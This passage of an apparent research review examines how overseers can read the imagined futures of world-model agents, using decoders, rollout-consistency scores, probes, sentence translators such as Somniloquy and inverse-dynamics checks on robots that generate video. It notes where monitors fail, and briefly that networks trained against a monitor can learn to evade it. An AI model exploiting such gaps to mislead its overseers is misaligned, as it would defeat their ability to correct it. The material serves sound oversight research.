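In a task with two rooms, the first two pictures matched closely, so the decoder worked on real scenes. The third showed the agent stuck against the dividing wall, but the real agent went through the doorway and still reached its goal. In a block-pushing task, the second picture was already blurry, so Bansal and colleagues used the decoder only to judge the position of objects, not fine detail.

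Bansal and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the second and third pictures to the world model, but the EfficientZero result suggests that the decoder can also contribute.

### A space the observer shares

Researchers can calibrate a rat's place cells because both they and the rat's brain track its position on the floor. The cells represent places whether or not those places contain food. In the eight-arm maze, the rats even replayed arms that no longer contained a reward.

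A MuZero agent in the same maze might not distinguish those arms. If two empty arms had the same value and nothing later depended on which one the agent entered, its model could represent both with a single latent state. A decoder would then produce the same picture for both arms, no matter how much data engineers used to train it.

Engineers can also calibrate a decoder by matching each latent state with the exact screen or board that produced it, but this works only for features that the latent state contains. Neuroscientists already have good evidence that place cells represent position, whereas an engineer who wants to know where MuZero predicts a bystander will be must first show that the latent state represents the bystander.

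## Simple control tasks: whether imagined states follow the real ones

In a task with simple physics, researchers can check a world model's predictions without decoding an image. In CartPole, a standard example, a pole is hinged to a cart that slides along a rail, and the agent has to move the cart to swing the pole upright from below and balance it. The cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity fully describe the system's state. A simulator computes exactly how these values change, so researchers can compare the agent's imagined states with the real ones.

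In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested agents on CartPole and two similar tasks and found that agents that controlled a system well often did not predict it well.

### What makes a latent model faithful

Suppose the delivery robot is about to drive one metre forward. Engineers can find the latent state for its next position by letting it drive and encoding the new camera image. They can also encode the present image and have the world model predict the step. A faithful model gives the same answer both ways, for every state s and action a:

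encode(T(s, a)) = f(encode(s), a)

Here T is the environment's rule for what happens after an action, and f is the world model. If the equation holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, because each prediction then starts from the latent state the encoder would have computed.

The definition also requires the encoder to give different states different latent states. Without this condition, an encoder that turned every image into the same vector would satisfy the definition, because a constant is trivial to predict. The garden model that used one latent state for a person on either side of the path does not meet this condition, although it is value equivalent to a model that tracks the person.

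No learned model meets the definition exactly, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure how close it comes with latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of a recorded episode and run the model forward H steps with the recorded actions and no new observations. Then they compare the result with the latent state that the encoder infers from what really happened:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σₑ ‖zₑ − ẑₑ‖² / Σₑ ‖zₑ − z̄‖²

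For each episode e, ẑₑ is the predicted latent state after H steps, zₑ is the encoded one, and z̄ is the average of the encoded states over all episodes. Suppose the latent state is a single number and the encoded states for three episodes are 2, 4 and 6. Predictions of 3, 4 and 5 have squared errors that add up to 2, while predicting the average every time gives 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The LRC is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, or 75 per cent. A model that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

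The comparison takes place entirely in the agent's latent space, so decoding errors can't affect it. But an encoder can score well by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also fitted probes to check whether the latent states contained the positions and velocities.

### Good control with poor predictions

The researchers tested three agents. TD-MPC2 plans a few steps ahead before each action and uses a learned value function to estimate the reward beyond that point (*TD-MPC2*, 2023). DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined rollouts and then acts without them. LeWM learns a world model from recorded episodes without rewards, and a separate planner uses that model to search for actions that lead to a goal.

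Besides CartPole, the tasks were Pendulum, in which the agent swings up a pole by twisting its pivot, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a small target. For each agent and task, the researchers trained four copies on the true state and four on images. They computed the LRC on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, with random actions.

The highest possible reward in the CartPole results below is 1,000. The velocity error is the probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels. The rewards for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with images come from *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same laboratory, which retrained these agents.

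| Agent | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% | 871 |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 11.5% | 894 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% | 757 |
| LeWM | Images | 96.7% | 10.2% | 151 |

When given images, TD-MPC2 solves the task even though its predictions have largely diverged from the real latent state after 10 steps, a fraction of a second. LeWM predicts those 10 steps far better but fails the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This conclusion seems too strong for LeWM when it is given the true state instead of images, since it still had an LRC of 99.9 per cent after 30 steps and usually got the pole up.

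TD-MPC2 can succeed because it encodes a new observation before every action, which stops its errors from building up. It also plans only a short way ahead. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, trained versions with rollouts of one, three and five steps, so a 10-step test may cover more steps than the agent ever uses. LRC also gives most weight to the parts of the latent state that vary most, whether or not they matter for choosing an action.

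LeWM's failure has a different explanation. Swinging up the pole takes much longer than 30 steps, so accurate predictions over a shorter period aren't enough. A planner also tries action sequences that may look nothing like those in the test episodes. Schmidt and colleagues found an extreme case on Reacher. A copy of LeWM trained on their random-action data had an LRC of 95 per cent over one second, but reached only 15 per cent of goals that were 25 steps away. A copy trained on LeWM's original data had an LRC of zero on the same test episodes, but reached 82 per cent of such goals. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the first copy's planner reached states that are rare in random data, where its model was unreliable. Earlier, He and colleagues found the same weakness in MuZero, whose errors were largest for action sequences it seldom chose.

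Random test actions could also make a model look worse than it is on the agent's ordinary plans. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the world models of five agents, including DreamerV3. Rollouts looked consistent when the agent's own policy chose the actions, but when an outside policy chose them, balls and paddles vanished and the ball changed direction for no reason. An overseer who reads only rollouts of actions the agent is likely to take may therefore see better rollouts than an LRC of 29.6 per cent suggests.

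### Missing velocities and scrambled states

A single image of a cart and pole shows where they are but not how fast they are moving, so an agent has to work out the velocities from successive frames. To find out how much of the prediction error this causes, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new copies of the model that received the true velocities along with each image. During the test, these copies received the velocities only at the start of a rollout and had to predict them from then on.

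TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent, and LeWM's from 96.7 to 99.6 per cent. DreamerV3's LRC fell to 37.9 per cent, possibly because its encoder received the velocities but the part of the model that predicts the next state did not. Better predictions hardly changed the rewards, and LeWM's rose only from 151 to 178. A copy of TD-MPC2 that received one frame and the velocities earned a reward of 865, although its LRC dropped from 79.5 per cent after 10 steps to 5 per cent after 30.

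The experiment also shows why a high LRC needs a second check. When LeWM received one frame and no velocities, its LRC after 10 steps was 79.4 per cent. But the probe's velocity error was about 130 per cent, so the latent states contained nothing useful about speed.

Images also make the state hard for the encoder to recover, because a small change in the pole's angle alters many pixels at once. The researchers isolated this difficulty by replacing the images with a scrambled version of the true state. They passed its five numbers (the angle takes two, a sine and a cosine) through up to three layers of a fixed, reversible transformation, so no information was lost. LeWM solved CartPole with no scrambling or one layer but failed with two or three, and its LRC fell along with its reward. The probe's position error rose from about 0.5 per cent with one layer to above 1.5 per cent with two, which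 suggests that controlling the pole requires very precise latent states.

Schmidt and colleagues later reduced both problems with a model that learns to predict up to 40 steps at a time instead of one, and predicts the change in the latent state instead of the next state itself. It solved CartPole even with five layers of scrambling. Two versions that worked from images had LRCs of 94 and 98 per cent over one second, but earned only 221 and 232 points. In a stricter test, which involved matching each prediction to the right future among more than 500 others, they succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. Predictions can evidently be close on average and still miss details needed for planning.

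### What a probe leaves out

A probe fitted to encoded observations can decode the robot's current position perfectly even when the world model mispredicts where the robot will be after it moves another metre.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with a planner that used CartPole's own simulator in place of a learned model. Before each action, the planner tried 50 random action sequences in the simulator and took the first action of the best one. The researchers then added increasing amounts of noise to every simulated step. The planner still received the true state, so that state could be decoded perfectly at every noise level, however wrong the simulated futures became. LRC detects the noise because it compares those futures with the real ones. Probes are better suited to detecting the opposite fault, which the researchers produced by keeping the simulator exact and adding noise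 to the encoder.

This limits what we can conclude from studies that find readable states in a world model. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted linear probes to two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. The scores below are R² for Breakout, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

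| What the probe read | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes found the paddle and the score just as easily in the raw pixels, so only the ball results show that the models made anything easier to decode. In IRIS, most of this gain came from the encoder, which alone reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02.

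Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the information the probes decode. Shifting its internal state along a probe's direction changed the predicted symbols, and larger shifts changed them more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is some evidence that IRIS uses the information, but a large enough shift in almost any direction would probably disturb the predictions. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the ball reappeared at the position implied by the probe.

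DIAMOND shows that a world model can score well on a probe and still be a poor model of the game. In Pong, Zhang's linear probe located the ball with an R² of 0.98. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of DIAMOND, which won by an average of 19.7 points out of a possible 21. They then froze its world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. In the real game, that policy lost by an average of 9.6 points. They trained only one copy of each agent, but four other agents showed the same kind of drop.

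Francisco and colleagues tested the more specific kind of intervention on TD-MPC2 in a pendulum task. They altered part of the latent state, made the corresponding change in a simulator, and compared what followed. An error of 1 means the model did no better than predicting that the change would have no effect. With standard settings, the error was 1.00 after 5 steps, 1.61 after 10 and 2.09 after 25. Without interventions, the same model's 10-step rollouts were clearly better than those of a program that looked up the most similar recorded state. So the model had learned more than a set of memorised paths, but not enough to predict the effect of an unfamiliar change. Francisco and colleagues point out that the model may represent the relevant physics outside the part of the latent state they altered, or in a form that their linear translation missed.

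### A false prediction can still be what the agent expects

An overseer can learn what an agent intends even from a rollout that is false about the world. When the delivery robot hit the hidden wheelbarrow, the overseer had understood its plan and was wrong only about the outcome. Suppose instead that the robot chooses a rollout straight through the tulips, but skids on wet gravel and misses them. That rollout is just as false, but the overseer would have had good reason to stop the robot.

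LRC counts both rollouts as errors. It measures whether the model is right about the world, but it can't show whether the rollout represents what the agent expects, because the researchers choose the actions, not the agent. To test that, they would need to compare decoded rollouts with what the agent later does, as Chung and colleagues did in Sokoban.

The answer also depends on how the agent uses its model. LeWM's planner chooses actions by comparing rollouts, so an error in a rollout can directly cause a wrong action. TD-MPC2 chooses actions using a short rollout and a value estimate, so if an engineer runs its model for 30 steps, the agent didn't use most of that rollout to choose its action. DreamerV3 doesn't use rollouts when it acts.

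A common way to detect unreliable rollouts is to train several predictors and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the type of world model that Dreamer agents use, on CartPole and three tasks with simulated bodies. When 50-step rollouts began in unfamiliar states, the predictors disagreed at first but soon agreed as closely as they did in familiar ones, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the correct ones. The rollouts appeared to drift back towards situations that were common in training, and they predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. An overseer decoding such a rollout would see an ordinary, successful future with low uncertainty at the point where the model was most wrong. The agent's policy may overestimate reward too, since it learns from rollouts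 like these.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, not as evidence that every latent world model fails this way. They tested three kinds of model on simple, deterministic tasks, and they leave open how the results would apply to environments that are random, partly hidden or much more complex.

### A rat that reaches the well

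The rats in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena took short, quick routes to the HOME well, but that success doesn't show that the paths in their hippocampus were accurate simulations of the trip. TD-MPC2, for example, balances a pole with a model whose predictions go wrong within 10 steps. A rat can see the walls of the box and correct its course as it runs, so it could reach the well even after a replay that was badly wrong about the route.

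The match between the decoded paths and the routes the rats then took is better evidence than the rats' success. But researchers can't give a rat's hippocampus a fixed series of movements and check where it predicts the rat will end up, as they do with TD-MPC2.

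## Dreamer agents: translating imagined futures into sentences

Even an accurate rollout is only a series of vectors. In the copies of DreamerV3 that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, each latent state had 1,536 numbers. Several groups have trained translators that turn these vectors into sentences, so that an overseer can read, for example, that a robot will grasp a cup by its handle. What the overseer can learn about the agent from such a sentence depends on when the agent imagines rollouts, and a Dreamer agent does so during training.

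### How Dreamer learns from imagination

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3's world model, which they call a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state has two parts, a memory h and a sample z:

memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

with an image: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

without an image: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

Here a is the action, x is the camera image, and ~ means "drawn at random from". The memory stores information about things the current image doesn't show, such as a person who has just walked behind a hedge. When the agent has an image, the encoder uses it to compute z. In a rollout there is no image, so the model samples z based on the memory alone, and different samples lead to different futures.

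The model learns from recorded experience to reconstruct each image and predict both the reward and whether the episode continues. One further loss term trains the guesses to match the encoder's samples. Another, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce samples that are easier to guess.

The policy then learns inside the model. Starting from a recorded moment, the model and the policy together produce a rollout of up to 16 steps, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state. Suppose the delivery robot is a Dreamer agent and its critic gives the garden gate a value of 1. With the same rewards as before, an imagined drive along the gravel totals 3. That is 2 more than the critic expected, so training makes those actions more likely from that latent state. An imagined drive through the flowers totals 0, which is 1 less than expected, so training makes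 it less likely. (The real procedure also discounts later rewards and blends in the critic's estimates along the way.)

When the trained agent acts, it encodes the latest image, updates its memory and samples an action from the policy "without lookahead planning". Even so, DreamerV3 was the first program to learn, from scratch and without human data, the long series of steps needed to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced its successor, Dreamer 4, which also learns its behaviour inside a world model.

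### A forecast of the policy

An overseer can still run the trained policy inside the world model, but the resulting rollout is a forecast of what the robot will do, not a record of its deliberation.

Unlike a search tree, such a forecast contains only actions the policy picked, so the overseer can't mistake a rejected option for a chosen one. But the forecast can't show whether the policy nearly chose another route, and if the forecast ends in disaster, the robot won't change course, because it doesn't use the forecast to choose its actions. A single rollout also shows only one possible course of action, since the policy samples its actions. The model's predictions also drift, as DreamerV3's did in CartPole.

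Adding a planner can make the rollouts part of the agent's decision. *Dream-MPC* (2026) starts from a rollout of Dreamer's policy, adds noise to create several candidates, and adjusts each sequence of actions to raise its predicted value. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence. An overseer who reads those rollouts sees futures the agent compared.

An overseer who wants to know why an ordinary Dreamer agent acted as it did can ask what would have made it act differently. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a second model that runs Dreamer's predictions backwards. Given the action a user wanted, this model generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken that action. In a study, 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game and chose the cause from 16 options.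 Those who also saw the generated pictures understood the agent significantly better. The researchers had deliberately trained the agent to depend on a fixed layout, so the causes may have been easier to picture than they would be with a more adaptable agent.

### Somniloquy

Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, built Somniloquy (the word means sleep talking), a translator for DreamerV3. They describe it as a way for an agent to state its plan before acting, although for Dreamer's policy the plan is a forecast in the sense above. The translator is a transformer that takes a sequence of latent states and outputs a description one word at a time.

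To train the translator, Barker and Leonetti wrote a rule-based program, called a narrator, for each environment. The narrator reads the simulator's true state, including where the agent and the objects are, and describes what happened over a stretch of recorded experience. The translator learns to produce the same description from the encoder's latent states for that stretch. After training, the agent no longer needs the narrator or the true state.

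Like a probe, the translator learns from encoded latent states but must then work on imagined ones. Dreamer's training helps by making the two kinds of state more similar.

Barker and Leonetti tested 16-step plans in two predictable environments. One was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and they kept its map the same throughout each training run. The other was a realistic simulated kitchen, where the agent earned a reward the first time it picked up each object. For each test, they translated a plan, carried it out in the simulator, and had the narrator describe the result. They compared the two descriptions with BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences also occur in the narrator's description.

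The translations scored consistently high in Crafter, even while the policy and latent states were still changing. Their scores in the kitchen were also good, but lower and more variable during training.

BLEU-4 can miss the detail an overseer needs. Suppose the narrator's description is "the agent walks to the table and picks up the knife", and the translation has "spoon" instead of "knife". Then 10 of the 11 words match, as do 9 of the 10 pairs, 8 of the 9 triples and 7 of the 8 four-word sequences. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions:

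(10/11 · 9/10 · 8/9 · 7/8)^(1/4) = 0.89

The test also leaves out changes of plan, because Barker and Leonetti carried out the same plan they had translated, whereas an agent acting normally would choose again after every image. A translator can also score well partly by learning what usually happens in a familiar kitchen, a problem that also affects attempts to put a language model's internal states into words. Comparing it with a second translator that received only the starting image would show how much the imagined states add.

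The third environment was a grid with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. A single translation can be right about the model and still differ from what happens, so Barker and Leonetti translated 30 rollouts from each starting state and compared the frequencies with the true probabilities. Their measure was the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the true probability of outcome i, and qᵢ is its share of the translations. If a teleporter is equally likely to lead to either of two places, and 18 of 30 translations mention one and 12 the other, the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Even a perfect system would average about 0.07 in this example, because 30 random draws rarely split evenly. Barker and Leonetti conclude that the translations captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately".

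They say a main limitation is that they can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the translation or from the world model. Also translating the encoded states from the real run would help separate the two, as it does with decoded pictures.

### A language model that chooses between imagined futures

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind with a real robot arm in *From Foresight to Forethought*. Their system uses DreamerV3's world model without its policy. A separate policy, trained on human demonstrations, proposes 100 sequences of movements, and the system groups them into six. For each of the six, the Dreamer model predicts about four seconds of latent states. A vision-language model receives these latent states in place of its usual images and describes the outcome in a sentence. The same model then reads the six sentences and the user's instruction and picks a sequence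 for the arm to carry out.

These sentences describe options the system considers before acting. An overseer can read the same text that the language model uses to choose among them.

Wu and colleagues tuned the language model on descriptions they wrote by hand and kept the Dreamer model frozen. On two tasks, lifting a cup and lifting a bag of chips, they judged 82 per cent of the language model's descriptions correct. When they replaced the predicted latent states with ones encoded from the real outcome, the figure rose only to 85 per cent. This suggests most of the errors came from translating the latent states into sentences.

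The language model learned from predicted latent states paired with descriptions of what really happened, so, like Guei and colleagues' picture decoder, it could have learned to correct the world model's regular mistakes. That would hide some of those mistakes in the comparison.

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the system's failures to the world model. In a test of each component, the predicted future was right in 80 per cent of cup trials and the description in 90 per cent. In the bag trials, the description was right less often than the prediction, at 70 per cent compared with 75. With 20 trials per task, these gaps amount to two trials for the cup and one for the bag.

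The sentences made the system more adaptable. Using them raised the success rate on the cup task from 30 to 80 per cent, but a classifier that judged the latent states directly did equally well. When the researchers changed the instruction to warn that the handle was covered in oil, so that the robot should grasp the rim, the system with sentences still succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the classifier, which had learned only the original preference, failed every time.

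### Sentences without a rollout

*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani et al., 2026) presents DILLO, a system that predicts outcomes in words without simulating them. DILLO takes a policy's current latent state and the movements the policy is about to make, and outputs a description of the expected result and a verdict on whether the movements will advance the task. The policies control simulated robot arms and are not Dreamer agents. A vision-language model generated the training descriptions from images of what happened, the exact positions of the gripper and the object, and whether the attempt succeeded.

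DILLO takes 0.26 to 0.38 seconds per decision, compared with 3.7 seconds for Wu and colleagues' system. Using the larger version to screen five candidate movements at each decision raised success rates by 3 to 15 percentage points on seven of eight sets of tasks, and slightly lowered them on the most varied set, which contains 90 tasks. The largest gains came from tests of 20 episodes, where 15 points means three more successes. The larger version's verdicts were right in 81 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the tasks.

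Writing a description seems to improve the verdict. Pappa and colleagues compared designs on five sets of tasks. The larger version averaged 78.9 per cent success when it wrote descriptions and 72.2 per cent when they trained it to give only the verdict. The policy alone achieved 74.7 per cent.

Pappa and colleagues argue that the latent state and the planned movements together contain nearly all the information needed to predict whether an action will succeed. Their results support this for the tasks they tested, but the latent state's contribution is harder to judge, because a command to move left already reveals that the gripper will probably move left. A version of DILLO given only the commands would show how much the latent state adds.

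| System | What the translator receives | Source of the training descriptions | Effect of the text on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somniloquy | Latent states from a Dreamer rollout | A program with fixed rules | None when the agent acts |
| Wu and colleagues' system | Latent states predicted by a frozen Dreamer model | The researchers | A language model reads it to choose |
| DILLO | The policy's current latent state and planned movements | A vision-language model with extra information | The verdict follows from it |

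### What the narrator leaves out

A translator can report only what its training descriptions mention, so Somniloquy's vocabulary is limited to the words its narrator can output. If the delivery robot's narrator has rules for gravel, grass and doors but none for tulips, the translator has no word for tulips, even if the latent states represent every flower. It would describe a drive through the flower bed as a drive across the garden.

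Barker and Leonetti give the example of a household robot that might carry red wine across a new carpet. Their method would warn the owner only if someone had included carpets in the narrator's rules. The owner could tell from a blurred patch in a decoded picture that something was unclear, but a sentence that omits the carpet gives no sign that anything is missing.

The usual scores don't reveal such omissions. In Barker and Leonetti's tests, the same narrator supplies both the training descriptions and the reference, so anything it ignores is missing from both. Pappa and colleagues check each description against the simulator by extracting directions of movement, but skip any direction the text doesn't mention. A description that correctly has the gripper moving left would get a perfect score even if the gripper also moved down onto someone's hand. Their other measure does penalise omissions,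 but only of facts that the training description would have included.

Designers can reduce the problem by having the narrator state whether each danger is present, as in "no person within one metre". The overseer can then tell a forecast in which a danger is absent from one in which the narrator didn't mention it. This works only for dangers someone has anticipated, and only if the latent states distinguish them. For other dangers, the overseer could look at Dreamer's own reconstructed images, but some newer versions don't produce any. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes two variants that learn to match or predict the encoder's output instead of reconstructing the image.

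Text can also lose information that the designers wanted to keep. *Imagine, Don't Narrate* tested three small generative models that predict how factors such as trust change during a conversation. All three learned these dynamics internally, but their text had lost 89 to 100 per cent of the signal by five steps ahead.

### Training the latent states to be readable

Barker and Leonetti trained Somniloquy in two ways. In one version, translation errors changed only the translator. In the other, which is the default, they also changed the world model:

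loss = Dreamer loss + 10 · translation loss

The factor of 10 makes the translation loss about as large as the loss for reconstructing images. In the kitchen, agents trained this way appeared to earn higher and steadier rewards over five training runs. In the grid their performance varied less, and in Crafter there was no significant difference. The descriptions may help because they focus the network on objects and events that matter for the task. The translations were about equally good in both versions.

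But once translation is part of the training target, a good translation is weaker evidence about what guides the agent. The network can reduce the translation loss by making the information its policy relies on easier to read, or by storing a description in a part of the latent state that the policy mostly ignores. Suppose the translator reads "gravel" or "flowers" from ten of the numbers in the robot's latent state, while the policy uses the others to steer. In familiar gardens, the sentences would match the robot's route because both depend on the same scene. In an unfamiliar garden, the ten numbers could indicate gravel while the robot turned into the flowers. Researchers could detect this by changing the ten numbers and seeing that the translation changes but the route doesn't.

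Nothing in Barker and Leonetti's results suggests that this happened. The translator worked about as well when it could not influence the latent states, so those states evidently already contained the necessary information. In these environments, an overseer could therefore use the more independent translator with little loss of readability. Where shared training brings a large benefit, engineers could fit a second translator to the frozen network and compare the two translators.

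Somniloquy's translations can also serve as rewards. Barker and Leonetti trained a world model and translator on random movement in a small grid, froze both, and then trained new policies inside the model. A policy earned a reward of 1 at the first imagined step where the translation contained the requested goal, such as going to the red key. For all four goals they tried, the policy succeeded every time in the real grid after 100 updates.

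The method worked there because the translations were reliable. In a more complicated world, some latent states might translate as "went to the red key" when the agent was nowhere near it, and a policy trained on translations would be rewarded for seeking out those states. The translator would then be a poor monitor for that policy. Researchers have found that networks trained against a monitor can learn to evade detection while continuing the behaviour it was supposed to catch.

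### A code nobody trained to be readable

Pfeiffer and Foster fitted their decoder to rats' place cells without training the cells to be readable, and the rats got chocolate milk regardless of the decoder's output. So when the decoded paths matched the routes the rats took, it could not be because the rats had learned to make their cells readable.

The same holds for a Dreamer agent only if its engineers fit the translator without changing the latent states.

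## Robots that generate a video with their actions

Some robots generate a video of the future along with their motor commands, so reading their plans takes no separate translator. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) call a program that does this a world action model. They built one, DreamZero, by taking a video generator with 14 billion parameters and training it further on recordings that pair a robot's camera images with the commands a human operator sent. Given recent images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, DreamZero starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a short video and matching commands remain.

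Ye and colleagues write the task as a product of two probabilities:

p(video, actions | present, instruction) = p(video | present, instruction) · p(actions | video, present)

The first factor predicts what the future will look like. The second, inverse dynamics, gives the actions that would produce a given movement. If the delivery robot were a world action model, it would generate a video of the gravel path rolling towards its camera and the wheel speeds that would produce that view. The equation doesn't show that the network determines the video before the actions, because one network produces both and almost any pair of related quantities can be factored this way.

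This looks close to ideal for an overseer, who can see the plan as video before the robot acts on it, without anyone having to fit a probe or choose a vocabulary. The video can also show things the engineers never thought about, such as tulips. But there is little time to watch, because DreamZero's two-armed robots carry out 1.6 seconds of commands at a time and compute the next set while they move. A program would therefore have to do most of the watching.

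Ye and colleagues observed that the robots' movements closely matched the generated videos, even when the behaviour was poor. They attribute most failures to errors in the video and write that the policy "faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts". They illustrate the match with examples, so an overseer can't tell from them how often the video and the movement diverge.

### A stapler that reached the scale only on video

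*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of divergence in a different model, Cosmos3. The instruction was to place a blue stapler on a scale. In the generated video, the stapler was on the scale by the 120th command. When the researchers ran the same commands in a simulator, starting from the same scene, the gripper moved towards the scale without the stapler, which was still on the table after the last of the 194 commands.

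Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, noticed the same gap while training Cosmos3. The model could often generate a video of a finished task before it could generate commands that reliably finished it.

EVO-WAM is a method for teaching a robot new tasks without new demonstrations. The model generates complete attempts, each with a video and commands, then trains on those that pass two checks.

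In the first check, a vision-language model describes the pictures before it receives the task. It then judges whether the robot has reached the goal and let go of the object where required, and whether the robot and the objects have kept their proper shape.

The second check uses an inverse dynamics model, a separate network that infers commands from a video. Zhou and colleagues trained it on recordings of both successful and failed attempts, since a failed attempt still shows which commands produce which movements. They compare the inferred commands â with the generated commands a:

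E = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

Each step of the simulated robot has 14 command values, measured in standard deviations of the recorded data, and n is the total number of values. The check rejects an attempt if E is above about 0.0042, so it rejected the stapler attempt, which scored 0.0063. Taking square roots gives a limit of 0.065 standard deviations and a typical discrepancy of 0.080, which is only slightly larger, although the robot never picked up the stapler.

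### What each check adds

Zhou and colleagues ran four rounds of generating, checking and training on seven simulated tasks. They compared the two checks with a version in which a simulator replaced the second check by running the commands and keeping only the attempts that worked.

| How they selected the training data | Success after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.9% |
| Video check alone | 43.7% |
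| Video check and inverse-dynamics check | 68.0% |
| Video check and simulator | 72.7% |

These figures are the success rates of the retrained robots, so they measure the quality of the training data. They show that many convincing videos came with commands that made poor training examples, but they don't mean that 43.7 per cent of the videos that passed the first check came true.

Another test is more relevant to someone who watches only the video. The researchers ran all the commands from 700 Cosmos3 attempts in the simulator, and 208 succeeded.

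| Check | Attempts accepted | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video check alone | 197 | 134 | 63 |
| Both checks | 107 | 92 | 15 |

An observer who relied on the video check would have been wrong about 32 per cent of the accepted attempts. Adding the inverse-dynamics check reduced this to 14 per cent but also rejected 42 attempts that would have worked.

The mismatch may be smaller in a working robot, which receives new camera images after each set of commands. Cosmos3 generated these whole attempts without any new images, so its errors could build up. The test also counted failed tasks rather than harm, so it doesn't show how often a video of harmless behavior accompanies harmful commands, which is what an overseer worries about most.

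### Checking the commands before the robot moves

Suppose the delivery robot generates a video of itself on the gravel path. An overseer's program could hold back the commands for a moment and take four steps:

1. Look for anything dangerous in the video.
2. Infer from the video the wheel speeds that would produce it.
3. Compare these with the wheel speeds the robot is about to use.
4. Release the commands if both checks pass, or stop the robot and call a person.

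If the commands would steer the robot into the flower bed, they should differ clearly from the ones inferred from the video. The program only has to detect that difference, so it doesn't need to predict where the commands lead.

For the same reason, the check can miss a plan that is consistent but wrong about the world. If a robot arm moves exactly as it does in the video but the stapler slips out of its gripper, the inferred commands will match the real ones. The check would also miss the wheelbarrow hidden behind the hedge, since the robot's wheels turn as the video implies until the robot hits it. A camera may not show some commands, such as how hard a gripper squeezes.

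Averaging can hide a brief error. Suppose one of the 14 command values is wrong by one standard deviation for 5 of 120 steps, and everything else matches. The average error is 5 / (120 × 14) = 0.0030, which passes. At 15 steps a second, the mistake lasts a third of a second, long enough to spoil a grasp. An overseer could also limit the largest error in any short period, though this would cause more false alarms.

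The inverse dynamics model must also work on generated video, which can be worse than the recordings used to train it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, used such a model to estimate the position and rotation of a robot's grippers in 1,750 simulator videos, with average errors of 3.28 millimetres and 1.42 degrees. These errors are small, but the simulator videos contained no smeared or missing arms. For generated videos, the researchers screen out such visual failures before they trust the measured path.

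Any fixed error limit will also reject some plans that look fine. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests with a real robot, a generated video showed three bowls stacked in the right order. The inverse-dynamics check rejected it because its error was 0.00817, just above that robot's limit of 0.00811.

The check becomes weaker evidence if engineers also use it to train the robot, as with a translator trained together with a Dreamer agent. The robot could learn to generate the commands that this inverse dynamics model predicts, whether or not they work. EVO-WAM shows little sign of this, since the actual success rate in the simulator rose from 58.3 per cent after the first round to 68.0 per cent after the fourth. An overseer would still do better with a second inverse dynamics model that played no part in the training.

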